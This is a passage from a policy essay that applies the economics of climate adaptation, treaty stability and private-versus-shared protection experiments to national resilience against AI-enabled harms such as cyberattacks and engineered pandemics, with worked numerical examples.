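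A government can set such a rule at home, but a hospital's network also connects it to foreign suppliers. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, expects the spread of AI agents to make this problem more common, since one firm's badly supervised agent could disrupt the firms connected to it. As an example from before AI agents, Jackson cites CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update in 2024 crashed the computers of customers it was meant to protect, including hospitals, airlines and banks in many countries. Jackson also recalls a worry from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that businesses would put off investing in security because others' neglect would make the spending useless.

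Firms can deal with some of this themselves. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines that screen could refuse passengers and bags from airlines that don't. A hospital could likewise refuse to connect its network to a careless supplier. This makes security something like a club good, because a firm has to protect itself to do business with the members. It works only if outsiders want to join the club, and a hospital with a single supplier for its scanners has little leverage over that supplier.

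Kunreuther and Heal point out that a person gains nothing from a vaccine if the disease spreads only from person to person and everyone else has been vaccinated. Vaccination is therefore prone to ordinary free riding, whereas on a computer network each party may be willing to act once the others do. A country preparing for AI-assisted attacks faces both problems, and a promise to act if others act would help much more with computer networks than with vaccines.

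### Protection that moves the attack elsewhere

Protecting one target can also make others less safe. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) shows that after airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings of planes fell sharply over the next three years while other hostage-taking, mostly kidnapping, rose greatly. The new attacks also tended to be deadlier. When the United States strengthened its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, attacks on embassy grounds became rarer, but attacks on American diplomats elsewhere became more common. Terrorists may also move from a well-protected country to a less protected one.

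If a gang carries out one attack a year, doing 100 of damage, and picks at random between two equally protected countries, each country's expected loss is 50. Defences cost 20 and divert the gang to the other country if it is unprotected. A country that buys them alone pays 20 instead of losing an expected 50, while its neighbour's expected loss rises to 100. The neighbour then buys defences too, and the gang goes back to picking at random. Each country's expected total cost is now 70, compared with 50 if neither had bought defences.

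That result holds only if defences divert attacks without stopping any. If they also make half of all attacks fail, each country's cost when both have them is 45, less than the original 50. Displacement is therefore a reason to prefer defences that would work even if everyone had them, rather than to leave hospitals unprotected. It also makes countries likely to spend too much on defences that merely make them a less attractive target than their neighbours.

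Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global terrorism*, find that a country will deter too much if only its interests at home are at risk, but too little if the terrorism is global. Its defences can help outsiders as well as harm them. The evidence for displacement is also mixed. After September 2001, attacks on Americans seem to have fallen abroad as well as at home, which one wouldn't expect if better security in the United States had simply pushed terrorists elsewhere.

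AI could increase or reduce displacement. A gang whose software can examine thousands of hospitals overnight can easily switch targets, so a small difference in protection could decide which one it attacks. But displacement occurs only if the gang has to choose between targets. If AI makes attacks so easy that the gang can hit every exposed hospital, protecting one does not put the others at greater risk.

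Pursuing the attackers has the opposite effect on other countries. As Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain, weakening a terrorist group makes all its targets safer, so each target country is tempted to leave the work to the others. It can also backfire if it wins the group sympathy and recruits. A government may therefore spend too much on diverting attacks and too little on catching the attackers. Policymakers who looked only at total spending on resilience would not see this imbalance.

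### The time available to prepare

Resilience loses much of its value if it arrives too late. A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive systems that their developers control, and becomes available to criminals only later. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, everyone else can see from the frontier model what attackers will soon be able to do, and has a chance to prepare.

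Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner expects controls on a capability to fail as it gets cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough soil to extract the uranium. Rules for the most advanced systems at any given time don't have this problem, because those systems remain expensive.

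Bernardi and colleagues give an early example of the fall in cost. In 2020, OpenAI spent an estimated $4.6 million or more on computing to train the language model GPT-3. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that pace, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3 required.

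The buffer can end well before training becomes cheap, because an attacker doesn't have to train a model if somebody else releases an equally capable open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 2025, Toner put the usual delay before such a release at months or years. She added that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. These lags measure the buffer only indirectly, because a model may catch up on general tests before or after it catches up at hacking, and criminals may take a while to put a new model to use.

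Theft can shorten the buffer. Meta's language model Llama leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. A new technique might also make an already downloaded model much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Toner suggests using the buffer for measures such as teaching the operators of power grids and water systems what to expect, building new defensive software with the best models, stockpiling protective equipment and working on vaccines that each protect against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in these fields and offers the list only as a sketch. The list mixes local goods, such as a national stockpile, with global ones, such as a broad vaccine, so countries wouldn't do everything on it even with a long buffer.

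She also names two ways to lengthen the buffer: forecasting a capability earlier and delaying its wide release. Suppose hospitals need 15 months to replace vulnerable equipment, and a hacking skill becomes widely available 12 months after it first appears. If the hospitals start work when the skill appears, they will be exposed for three months. If tests show six months in advance that the skill is coming, they have 18 months and finish in time. Delaying wide release by three months would also give them enough time. Such a delay is a temporary form of AI restraint, and other developers can undo it by releasing their own models sooner. Better forecasting doesn't have this weakness, and every country can use a forecast once someone publishes it.

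Toner expects less from adaptation if people lose control of AI systems, because humans have no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI. They suggest limits on automation in risky fields, human approval for important decisions, and powers for government agencies to remove a harmful AI from its position. These measures would have to work while people could still enforce them, because all resilience depends on survivors who are able to act.

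### Who gets the best models first

Frontier models are useful for defence, so the length of a defender's buffer depends on when it can use them. A bank that can search its own systems with a new model on the first day gets the whole buffer, while a hospital that has to wait until the model goes on general sale gets only what is left by then.

AI developers decide who gets access to new capabilities first. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking. When OpenAI announced Astra in September, it said it planned to expand access and relax those safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. A few American companies can therefore influence which foreign hospitals and power grid operators prepare early, although foreign voters can't hold them to account.

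Restricting access to a model that is good at finding flaws isn't necessarily selfish, because each new user may leak what the model finds or turn out to be an attacker. Admitting too many members to an ordinary club causes crowding, but here it exposes the flaws and shrinks the buffer. A club of ten is too small if it leaves most power grids unprotected, but a club of a million would hardly restrict access.

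Who the members are matters more than how many there are. A bank that uses the model to repair its own systems keeps most of the benefit. The maintainers of a widely used open-source program could use the same access to produce repairs that protect everybody, including people the developer would never have let in. Admitting them turns a club good into a global public good. They are unlikely to be the developer's best customers, so the developer may not admit them without help from governments. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to provide defensive access, in the hope that frontier models will repair flaws faster than more widely available models can exploit them.

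### Whether states will pay for their own protection

A country keeps most of the benefit of hospital backups, retraining and grid repair plans, so it has reason to supply them, but it may not do so in time. Road safety offers some encouragement. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of cars kept growing, because of seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. This didn't require a treaty to limit the number of cars. But cars had been common for decades by then, and an adaptation buffer may last only months.

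Governments sometimes act early. Bernardi and colleagues report that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI systems that can find software flaws to become widely available. But such preparation is politically awkward. If no attack happens, ministers have nothing to show for the money, and voters can't easily tell whether the defences worked or there was no attack to stop.

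Jackson argues that governments should prepare even if they care only about competing with other countries. In Jackson's account, the benefits of AI arrive over many years, together with the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, so the country that ends up ahead is the one that accumulates the largest *net* benefit. Most discussion of an AI race assumes instead that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced system wins. Jackson shows how a follower that manages the risks slightly better can overtake the leader, using an example in which the follower's costs are 5% lower.

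That 5% matters more when AI does more damage. Suppose AI benefits each country by 100 a year, and the follower starts three years late. If AI also does 90 of damage a year, the leader nets 10 a year and the follower 14.5, so the follower overtakes it in the tenth year. If the damage is only 20, the leader nets 80 and the follower 81, and catching up takes 243 years. Jackson accepts that resilience is a less important source of advantage in favourable futures. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade a government that expects AI to be mostly harmless, even though such a government most needs persuading.

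Governments' published strategies suggest that they haven't adopted this view. Jackson finds that American, Chinese and European plans all include some management of AI risks, but none treats it as a source of national advantage. In the American plan, advantage comes from fast development and deployment. Companies are behind as well. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of firms already using AI, which Jackson cites, only one in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

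Competition could encourage local resilience and discourage global resilience. A government that wants to suffer less from AI than its rivals has reason to fund backups for its own hospitals, but it also has reason to keep good defensive software to itself. Jackson's argument therefore supports the claim that states will supply the local measures in the table, but it is much weaker for open-source repairs, since those help a rival just as much.

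A government also needs to know how well prepared its country is. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring this with indicators of three kinds:

- *Vulnerability* covers the background conditions that make harm more likely. For cyberattacks, it includes how much a country relies on digital services.
- *Coping capacity* covers what is available in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency teams and people with security skills.
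- *Adaptive capacity* covers policies that reduce the risk over the longer term, such as training programmes and security standards for infrastructure.

They tried the framework on Australia, using public data. The results pointed to weaknesses in areas including medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could be used for chemical or biological weapons, and the security habits of government bodies. They couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Much of the data came from international rankings, and a badly prepared country can still rank highly if most others are worse. They also couldn't find a cybersecurity index detailed enough to be useful. Governments with less data than Australia, a rich country with good statistics, will find it even harder to assess their resilience and decide what to buy.

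### Countries without the staff or institutions

Many developing countries lack capable institutions as well as data. Bernardi and colleagues write that successful adaptation depends on institutions with the technical skill, money and organisation to monitor AI risks and respond to them. Several of Gandhi and colleagues' general indicators of vulnerability measure how well a state works, such as how much tax it raises, whether it controls its own territory and how impartial its public services are. A government that scores badly on all of these may want hospital backups as much as any other but be unable to provide them.

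Some measures are easy to import. An open-source software patch is free to download, and countries can copy each other's rules for screening DNA orders. Many airports adopted similar security checks after September 2001, including in countries that could not have designed them. But a hospital needs somebody to install the patch, a screening rule needs inspectors, and a power grid can be restarted only if enough engineers know how. A country can hire foreign companies for some of this work, but it may then have to rely on them, or on their governments, during the next attack. If several countries are attacked at once, others will probably get help first.

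This wouldn't apply equally to all developing countries, which include India, with its very large software industry, and states that barely function outside their capitals. Poverty can also reduce exposure, because a ransomware gang can't lock records that a clinic keeps on paper. The most exposed countries may be those in between, which have moved banking, health records and tax collection online faster than they have trained people to protect them.

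A developer in a rich country may overlook these differences when it decides whether a model is safe to release. If it judges by how well American hospitals could cope, it will underestimate the harm in countries where hospitals have no security staff. It would then be using American resilience to justify a release that mainly harms people who don't share that resilience.

As with adaptation finance, rich countries have more selfish reason to help with some measures than with others. A laboratory that detects an engineered virus in Kinshasa gives France an earlier warning, so France gains by helping to pay for it, whereas restoring patient records at a hospital in Kinshasa does almost nothing for France. Poor countries will therefore find it hardest to get foreign money for measures whose benefits are mainly local.

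## How self-protection changes the incentive to cooperate

Once a country has built a sea wall, it has less to lose from the next tonne of carbon dioxide, whoever emits it. It therefore has less reason to cut its own emissions and less to gain from a treaty. A state whose hospitals and banks can withstand AI-assisted attacks may likewise have less reason to limit AI. Economists have analysed the climate version in some detail and tested a simplified form of it in the laboratory. Claims about the AI version rest mostly on reasoning from those results.

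### Ten countries that can adapt

In the ten-country example, suppose the world would emit 100 units if nobody abated. Each unit emitted does 1 of damage to every country, so each country gains 1 from every unit abated anywhere. Abating q units costs a country q²/2. If every country adapts and so lowers the damage per unit to 0.6, each gains only 0.6 from a unit of abatement. Acting alone, each country then abates 0.6 units instead of 1, and the world total falls from 10 to 6. The jointly optimal total also falls, from 100 to 60.

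Less abatement is not in itself waste. If a cheap wall prevents the damage, the world can do without the expensive cuts that would have prevented the same damage. The loss arises because a country that adapts doesn't count what its weaker effort costs the others. If one country adapts alone, it abates 0.4 units less, so each of the other nine suffers 0.4 more damage. Whether the world gains on balance depends on the price of adapting:

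| Price of adapting | Gain to one country that adapts alone | Effect on the other nine together | Effect on the world | Effect on each country if all ten adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +16.1 | −3.6 | +12.5 | +13.9 |
| 35 | +1.1 | −3.6 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

At a price of 35, each country does better by adapting, whatever the others do, yet all ten end up worse off than if none had adapted. This happens only in a narrow range of prices, from about 34 to 36. At most prices, a country that adapts in its own interest also makes the world better off.

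Adaptation has a much larger effect on what countries can gain from a treaty. Moving from separate action to the joint optimum saves each country 40.5 before anyone adapts, but only 14.6 once all ten have adapted. If adapting costs 20, countries that adapt and act separately each bear total costs of 76.6, which a full treaty would reduce to 62. If they had agreed on full abatement before adapting, each would have borne only 50. At that price, adaptation is worthwhile only because the countries expect not to cooperate.

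With adaptation, the largest stable treaty still has three members, because that limit doesn't depend on how much a unit of abatement is worth. But the treaty adds less abatement, raising the total from 6 to 9.6, compared with 10 to 16 without adaptation.

If only some countries can afford to adapt, countries' interests diverge. Suppose three rich countries adapt and seven poor ones can't. Under the treaty that is best for the ten as a group, every country abates 8.8 units, and each rich country gains about 9 while each poor country gains about 41. If adaptation lowered the rich countries' damage to 0.3 per unit, each of them would lose about 10 by joining such a treaty. The poor countries could in principle pay the rich ones to join and still be much better off, but it is hard to imagine a climate treaty on those terms.

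### Adapting early to shift the burden

In this example, no country abates more when another abates less, because each unit of abatement is worth the same however much the world abates. If extra abatement is worth less as the total rises, a country that abates less leads others to abate more, so countries can use early adaptation as a tactic to shift abatement onto others.

*The Timing and Strategic Role of Self-Protection* (Zehaie 2009) compares countries that protect themselves before, after or at the same time as they abate. When protection comes first, it shifts some of the abatement to other countries. Suppose the next unit of abatement is worth 6 minus total abatement to each of two neighbouring countries, and costs a country the number of units it has already abated. Each abates 2 units. If one first builds a wall that lowers its value for the next unit to 5 minus the total, it abates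 1.33 units and its neighbour abates 2.33. The neighbour makes up half of the shortfall, and its total abatement cost rises from 2 to 2.7. A government that foresees this has reason to build a bigger wall than the danger of flooding alone would justify. It would have no such reason if the neighbour had to choose its abatement before seeing the wall.

Zehaie also found that the incentive to shift costs is greater if countries cooperate on abatement alone, and that such cooperation may leave the environment worse off. This is plausibly because a treaty requires larger cuts than countries would make separately, so they have more costs to shift. Countries in Harstad's model build too few wind farms before a negotiation for a similar reason. Both models imply that countries prepare for talks by making themselves look like poor candidates for deep cuts. *Adaptation to climate change* (2016) models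 a world where only some countries coordinate, and likewise finds that environmental costs are higher, for individual countries and the world, if countries can use adaptation strategically.

It is debatable whether countries adapt before they decide on emissions cuts. Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, set this order aside because climate policy historically began with emissions cuts. But a sea wall lasts for decades, and members of the Paris Agreement submit new pledges every five years, so a wall built this year will still be standing when the country that built it decides on several later rounds of cuts.

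Countries' incomes matter as well as their timing. In Buob and Stephan (2011), *To mitigate or to adapt*, regions first choose how much to mitigate and then how much to adapt, and mitigation brings benefits only in the future. If mitigation makes further adaptation cheaper, as it might if lower seas need lower walls, rich regions do both and poor regions only mitigate. But developing countries already pay for some adaptation themselves. The model probably divides regions so sharply because it treats mitigation and adaptation as perfect substitutes in providing protection, even though emissions cuts can't help a farmer facing a drought next summer.

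### Whether adaptation can make treaties larger

Bayramoglu and colleagues found conditions in which adaptation strengthens cooperation, rather than weakening it as in the cases discussed so far. Suppose other countries cut their emissions so much that the Netherlands decides it can do without a higher sea wall. Without the wall, each further centimetre of sea-level rise would do it more harm, so the cuts abroad give it more reason to cut its own emissions.

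An extra unit of abatement abroad directly lowers the value of the next unit at home by g, but it also raises that value indirectly because the country adapts less. If each unit of adaptation lowers the value of abatement by f, and the cost of the next unit of adaptation rises by d with each unit bought, then adaptation falls by f/d and the value of abatement at home rises by f²/d. Countries match one another's cuts if f²/d is greater than g. For example, if g is 0.1, f is 0.4 and d is 0.8, the direct effect lowers the value of abatement by 0.1, but the drop in adaptation raises it by 0.2.

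When countries match one another's cuts in this way, outsiders no longer offset part of a treaty's cuts, and a large treaty can be stable. But large treaties were rarely stable in the simulations. In one set, with ten countries and 2,620 valid combinations of values, Bayramoglu and colleagues found a stable treaty of three countries in 2,616 cases and of all ten in the other four. Countries matched one another's cuts in all of these cases, so matching alone is not enough to make a large treaty stable. Where countries didn't match cuts, adaptation sometimes made the stable treaty smaller. Even then, countries were better off with adaptation than without it, because it saved them more than they lost from reduced cooperation.

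The few large treaties also achieve less than their size suggests. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021), in *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, measured how much such treaties improve on no cooperation. In a typical simulation with 100 countries, full cooperation would have raised world welfare by 176%, but only three countries joined and welfare rose by 0.2%. In the simulations where all 100 countries joined, full cooperation raised welfare by 0.01% or less. When adaptation works well enough to keep every country in a treaty, the treaty apparently adds almost nothing to welfare. The same pattern appeared when treaty members set their emissions cuts first and outsiders then responded.

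Finus and colleagues found an exception. They usually assume that mitigation and adaptation are *substitutes*, meaning that more of one makes the other less valuable. If they are *complements*, so that more of one makes the other more valuable, a treaty of all 100 countries can be stable and achieve a great deal, but only if the link is very strong. When the link was weaker, the treaty still had three members, although full cooperation would have been worth even more than before. Finus and colleagues doubt that the exception applies to climate change. They found only one claimed example in the literature, about flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers. The exception may be more relevant to AI, where restraint can give people time to build defences.

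Borrero and Rubio (2021), in *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game*, reached a similar view of climate treaties in a different way. In their model, a treaty of all countries can be stable only if adaptation is extremely effective. Otherwise, a treaty that covers both emissions and adaptation has three members, and one that covers only adaptation has at most six. They conclude that, for realistic parameter values, adaptation doesn't encourage countries to join.

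Governments could also deliberately link self-protection to mitigation. Doncaster, Tavoni and Dyke (2017) propose that everyone pay for insurance against climate damage, with a premium that falls as the group gets closer to its mitigation target. If the target is $100 a head, the premium would have to be at least $400 when there is no mitigation. Each person's voluntary contribution to the target then lowers their own bill. They report that the result holds for nations as well as individuals, and for players with unequal wealth and vulnerability. Nobody has tried the scheme, and a country that preferred to build its own defences and go without insurance would not face this incentive.

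### Early experiments with private protection

Economists can also study this choice by giving people money and observing how they spend it. Hasson, Löfgren and Visser ran an early experiment of this kind in 2010. *Treatment effects of Climate Change risk on mitigation and adaptation behaviour* (2012) describes a game in which players could pay for mitigation, which made a disaster less likely for their whole group, or for adaptation, which helped only themselves. Making the disaster worse didn't significantly change how much players spent on mitigation, but trust seemed to matter for cooperation. Because each group played only once, the game can't show whether people switch to protecting themselves after seeing others fail to contribute.

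In *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, Gross and De Dreu (2019) introduced a game in which groups of four had ten rounds to pay for shared protection, private protection or both. Anyone with neither at the end lost their remaining money. Groups wasted money and failed to coordinate at several prices of private protection. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) found that private protection weakened support for shared protection and widened the gap between rich and poor, particularly when some players had better access to private protection.

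Gross and Böhm then let groups abolish the private option. Many were willing to, and abolishing it increased support for shared protection and reduced inequality. All three experiments used students in the Netherlands, so people elsewhere might behave differently.

### 7,504 students in 34 countries

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, ran the game with 7,504 students in 1,876 groups of four. Each group had two rich players, who started with 120 units of money, and two poor players, who started with 80. In each of ten rounds, a player could spend up to 20 units. Private protection cost a player 60 units, and shared protection cost the group 160. Players who ended the game with neither lost everything they hadn't spent.

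A group that relied only on shared protection kept 240 of its 400 units, compared with 160 if all four members bought private protection instead. Shared protection therefore left everybody better off, provided the group could be relied on to pay for it.

The rich had more reason to doubt that it could. Suppose each player had to choose at the start between private protection and contributing 40% of their money to the shared kind, which would be exactly enough if everyone did it. A rich player would keep 60 for certain by going private, or 72 if the shared plan succeeded. On average, the shared plan is better for that player only if its chance of success is above 83%. A poor player would keep 20 by going private or 48 if the shared plan succeeded, so a 42% chance is enough. (The real choice was less stark, because players could watch the group's total and change course.)

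Overall, 1,151 groups (61%) paid for shared protection. That rate lies between the two thresholds, and the players' choices were consistent with the calculation. Among rich players, 62% bought private protection, compared with 32% of poor players, and the rich bought it more often in all 34 countries.

| | Rich players | Poor players |
|---|---|---|
| Bought private protection | 62% | 32% |
| Share of money given to shared protection | 31% | 40% |
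| Average amount given | 37.6 | 31.8 |
| Ended with no protection | 6% | 16% |

Before playing, the students said it would be fair for the rich to give about 43% of their money and the poor about 40%. In the game, the poor kept to their share but the rich didn't. It made no detectable difference whether players had become rich by lottery or by doing better at adding up numbers. Malthouse and colleagues suggest that once the game began, players thought less about fairness than about how to respond to the rest of their group.

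The average group kept 86 units, compared with the 240 it could have kept through shared protection and the 160 it would have kept if everyone had bought private protection. Part of the money went on paying twice, since in four fifths of the groups that achieved shared protection, at least one player had also bought private protection. Only 15 of the 1,876 groups kept the full 240. Groups in which nobody bought private protection kept an estimated 167 units, those with three buyers kept 54, and those with four kept 76. A partial move towards self-protection was associated with the worst results, probably because the remaining players struggled to raise the 160 units needed for shared protection without the others' help.

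Inequality rose in every country. The average Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, rose from 0.10 to 0.71, excluding groups that lost everything. The usual formula can't exceed 0.75 in a group of four, and it rises automatically whenever a player ends up with nothing, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The poor were more than twice as likely as the rich to finish without protection.

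Groups that gave more to shared protection in the first round were more likely to achieve it. Each extra unit was associated with 11% higher odds of success, and the figure was similar across countries, from 10% in Pakistan to 13% in the United Kingdom. If this held for larger amounts, a group that gave ten more units than a group with a 50% chance of success would have a 74% chance. Each additional *conditional cooperator*, a player who gave more after the others had given more, was associated with 56% higher odds of success. But groups chose how much to give, so generous first rounds may partly be a sign of trusting groups that would have succeeded anyway.

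A more important limit is that every group in the experiment had the private option, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Players who bought private protection may have caused the shared plan to fail, or they may have bought it because they saw the plan failing. Evidence that the option itself does harm has to come from the earlier Dutch experiments, especially from the groups that abolished the option.

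The game also differs from climate change in two important ways. Its private protection worked perfectly, while no sea wall does. Its shared protection had no value until the group had paid all 160, whereas every tonne of carbon kept out of the air reduces warming a little. Falling short was therefore worse in the game than it would be in climate policy, and fear of it may have led players to buy their own protection.

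### Time to build defences

None of these players had to choose between restraining AI and protecting themselves from it, and the treaty models were written for emissions, so any conclusions about AI from this work are inferences. They are easier to draw for some harms than others, and they depend a lot on timing.

Restraint on AI often means delay, which lengthens the adaptation buffer in which countries can prepare. Restraint and resilience can therefore be complements, but they aren't always. In the earlier example, a hacking skill reaches criminals after 12 months, while a country's hospitals need 15 months to prepare. Suppose the hospitals' defences prevent 90% of the damage, and developers can delay the spread by three months. The table uses invented numbers to show the damage over the first two years for two kinds of attack. In a single wave, criminals strike every exposed system as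 soon as they can and do 100 units of damage. In steady attacks, they do 100 units of damage a year.

| | Single wave | Steady attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, no defences | 100 | 100 |
| Delay only | 100 | 75 |
| Defences only | 100 | 32.5 |
| Delay and defences | 10 | 7.5 |

Against a single wave, delay and defences are strong complements, because the delay alone only postpones the damage and the defences alone come three months too late. Against steady attacks, the delay saves 25 whether or not the country builds defences, so each is worth having without the other.

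Delaying steady attacks by a further three months would save another 25 for a country without defences, but only 2.5 for a country that had finished building them. The defended country can rely on its resilience instead of on others' restraint. States would therefore probably favour delay while they are still preparing and lose interest once they feel safe.

Rich states will probably feel safe first. If American hospitals need 15 months to replace vulnerable equipment and Kenyan hospitals need 30, the American government may lose interest in delay halfway through the Kenyan programme. The United States also has far more say than Kenya over when American companies release their models. Its position resembles that of the rich players in the experiment, who could afford to leave the shared plan and often did, although those players couldn't cancel the plan for everyone else.

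Resilience doesn't always create such a gap. A repair to open-source software protects Kenyan and American hospitals alike, provided both install it. If the repair makes a hacking model less dangerous everywhere, it may be right to restrain that model less, just as it can be right to cut emissions less when sea walls are cheap. The danger comes mainly from protection that a few states can buy for themselves, such as backups, trained staff and early access to defensive models.

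### Which harms leave states a private way out

A rich state can protect itself fairly well against ordinary cybercrime, so resilience is likely to weaken its support for lasting restraint. The same goes for job losses. A government that can retrain its workers and support them in the meantime has less reason to slow the spread of AI, even if the same products put people out of work in countries that can't afford retraining.

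Self-protection works less well against engineered pandemics. A rich country can stockpile masks and buy the first doses of a vaccine, and Malthouse and colleagues count the excessive stockpiling of vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic as a private solution. But a stockpile doesn't keep the disease out, and a country can't make a vaccine in advance against a virus nobody has seen. Restraint and resilience look more like complements here. A year's delay before AI can help someone make a pathogen is worth more if laboratories use the year to improve vaccines and disease surveillance. A government that wrongly believes its stockpile will be enough will value the delay less.

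If people lose control of an AI system that can act anywhere in the world, national defences may do little to protect any country, rich or poor, so countries would not be tempted to rely on them. *Adapting and Mitigating to Climate Change* similarly finds that the risk of a climate catastrophe makes mitigation more attractive relative to adaptation, because cutting emissions makes the catastrophe less likely and adaptation doesn't. For AI, the same reasoning favours restraint and safety research over national defences. It applies less to a gradual loss of control, because institutions that can still overrule AI systems may stop the process before it becomes a catastrophe.

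Resilience could also make states more or less likely to race, depending on what it protects them from. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally capable states may both pause if the harm each would suffer from a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, but below that threshold both race. If better defences reduced that harm from 3 to 1.5 times the value of a safe win, two states that had been pausing would both start racing, which would make a catastrophe much more likely.

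Some kinds of resilience, such as defences against a rival, might instead make states more willing to hold back. A government that expects to withstand a Chinese or American cyberweapon has less to fear from coming second in an AI race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of such a race, this means lower enmity, and halving enmity can be enough to remove the danger between two teams. The real effect would surely be smaller, and a rival might see strong defences as preparation for an attack.

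All this assumes that governments know how well protected they are. In the experiment, a player who had paid 60 units was safe and knew it. Governments don't have that certainty about AI, as Gandhi and colleagues' trial in Australia showed. A state may give up restraint for protection it only thinks it has, and it could discover the mistake after the model is in wide use.

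## What the comparison implies for international agreements

The right kind of agreement depends on why a good is in short supply. If countries are leaving emissions cuts to one another, a penalty for staying out may bring them in. The same penalty doesn't help a country that wants to eradicate polio but can't pay its nurses. When one laboratory could develop a vaccine for everybody, the main questions are who pays for the work and who gets the vaccine.

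### Penalties for staying out

Suppose a treaty asks each country in the ten-country example to abate 5 units, half the joint optimum. Joining leaves a country 8 worse off, however many others have joined, because its extra cuts cost it 12 and bring it only 4 in benefits. So no country joins, although each would get 37.5 if all ten joined and only 9.5 if none did.

If each member can impose a penalty of 2.5 on each outsider at no cost to itself, three members can impose only 7.5, so a fourth country still prefers to stay out. Four members can impose 10, so a fifth joins, and the penalty grows with every new member. Once all ten countries have joined, nobody pays a penalty. But having no members is also stable, so the first few countries have to join together. A more ambitious treaty may fail altogether. If members had to abate the full 10 units, joining would cost a country 40.5, while nine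 members could impose a penalty of only 22.5.

The best-known treaty with such penalties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs, and to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, that they would also stop importing from non-members. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers and suppliers in member countries. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was meeting the Protocol's limits, so a country that cut its CFCs enough could avoid the penalty without joining.

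Brack, who studied these trade rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about what the rules were for. Some had mainly wanted as many members as possible, while others had wanted to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and saw wide membership as a side effect. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiations on plastic pollution, recommends such rules both to attract members and to stop countries from profiting by staying out.

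Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but it is hard to tell how much the trade rules contributed. Few companies made CFCs, affordable substitutes soon appeared, and the United States expected large health benefits from its own cuts. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace, and a ban on trade in everything made with them would stop most trade.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a milder penalty. Club members would keep their domestic carbon prices at or above an agreed target, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A tariff based on the carbon emitted in making each product would miss most emissions, though it sounds fairer. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a tariff would hardly affect its coal plants.

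In one of Nordhaus's calculations, the United States is deciding whether to join a climate club with a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, which the other rich countries have already joined. Without a tariff on non-members, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year, because it would spend $11.6 billion more on abatement and avoid only $3.4 billion in climate damage. With a 4% tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring it $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining non-members. After subtracting the $8.2 billion, it would be $44.1 billion better off joining. The gain from its own tariffs would disappear once every country had joined, but the United States would still be $7.4 billion better off as a member.

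Small tariffs can benefit a large importer because they push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. Members therefore have a selfish reason to carry out the threat, which isn't true of most sanctions. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions with tariffs from 0% to 10%. No region joined without a tariff, and the results with one depended heavily on the carbon price:

| Target carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joins | Effect of the tariff |
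|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at a tariff of 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at a tariff of 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even a 10% tariff leaves some regions outside |

The club struggles at $100 for the same reason the ten-country treaty failed at 10 units. A country that bears a tenth of the damage would have to raise its carbon price from $10 to $100, instead of from $2.50 to $25. Each further cut costs more than the last, but the penalty for staying out doesn't rise to match. Older estimates of the social cost of carbon are already around $150 a tonne, so a club that can enforce $50 would be a great improvement on voluntary pledges but would still fall well short of the optimum.

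Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) tested the idea in a model with many industries and global supply chains. Adding carbon border taxes to existing tariffs achieved only 3.4% of the carbon reduction that optimal worldwide carbon pricing would achieve. A club that used such taxes as a penalty achieved 33% of that reduction if the European Union started it alone, and 68% if the European Union, the United States and China started it together.

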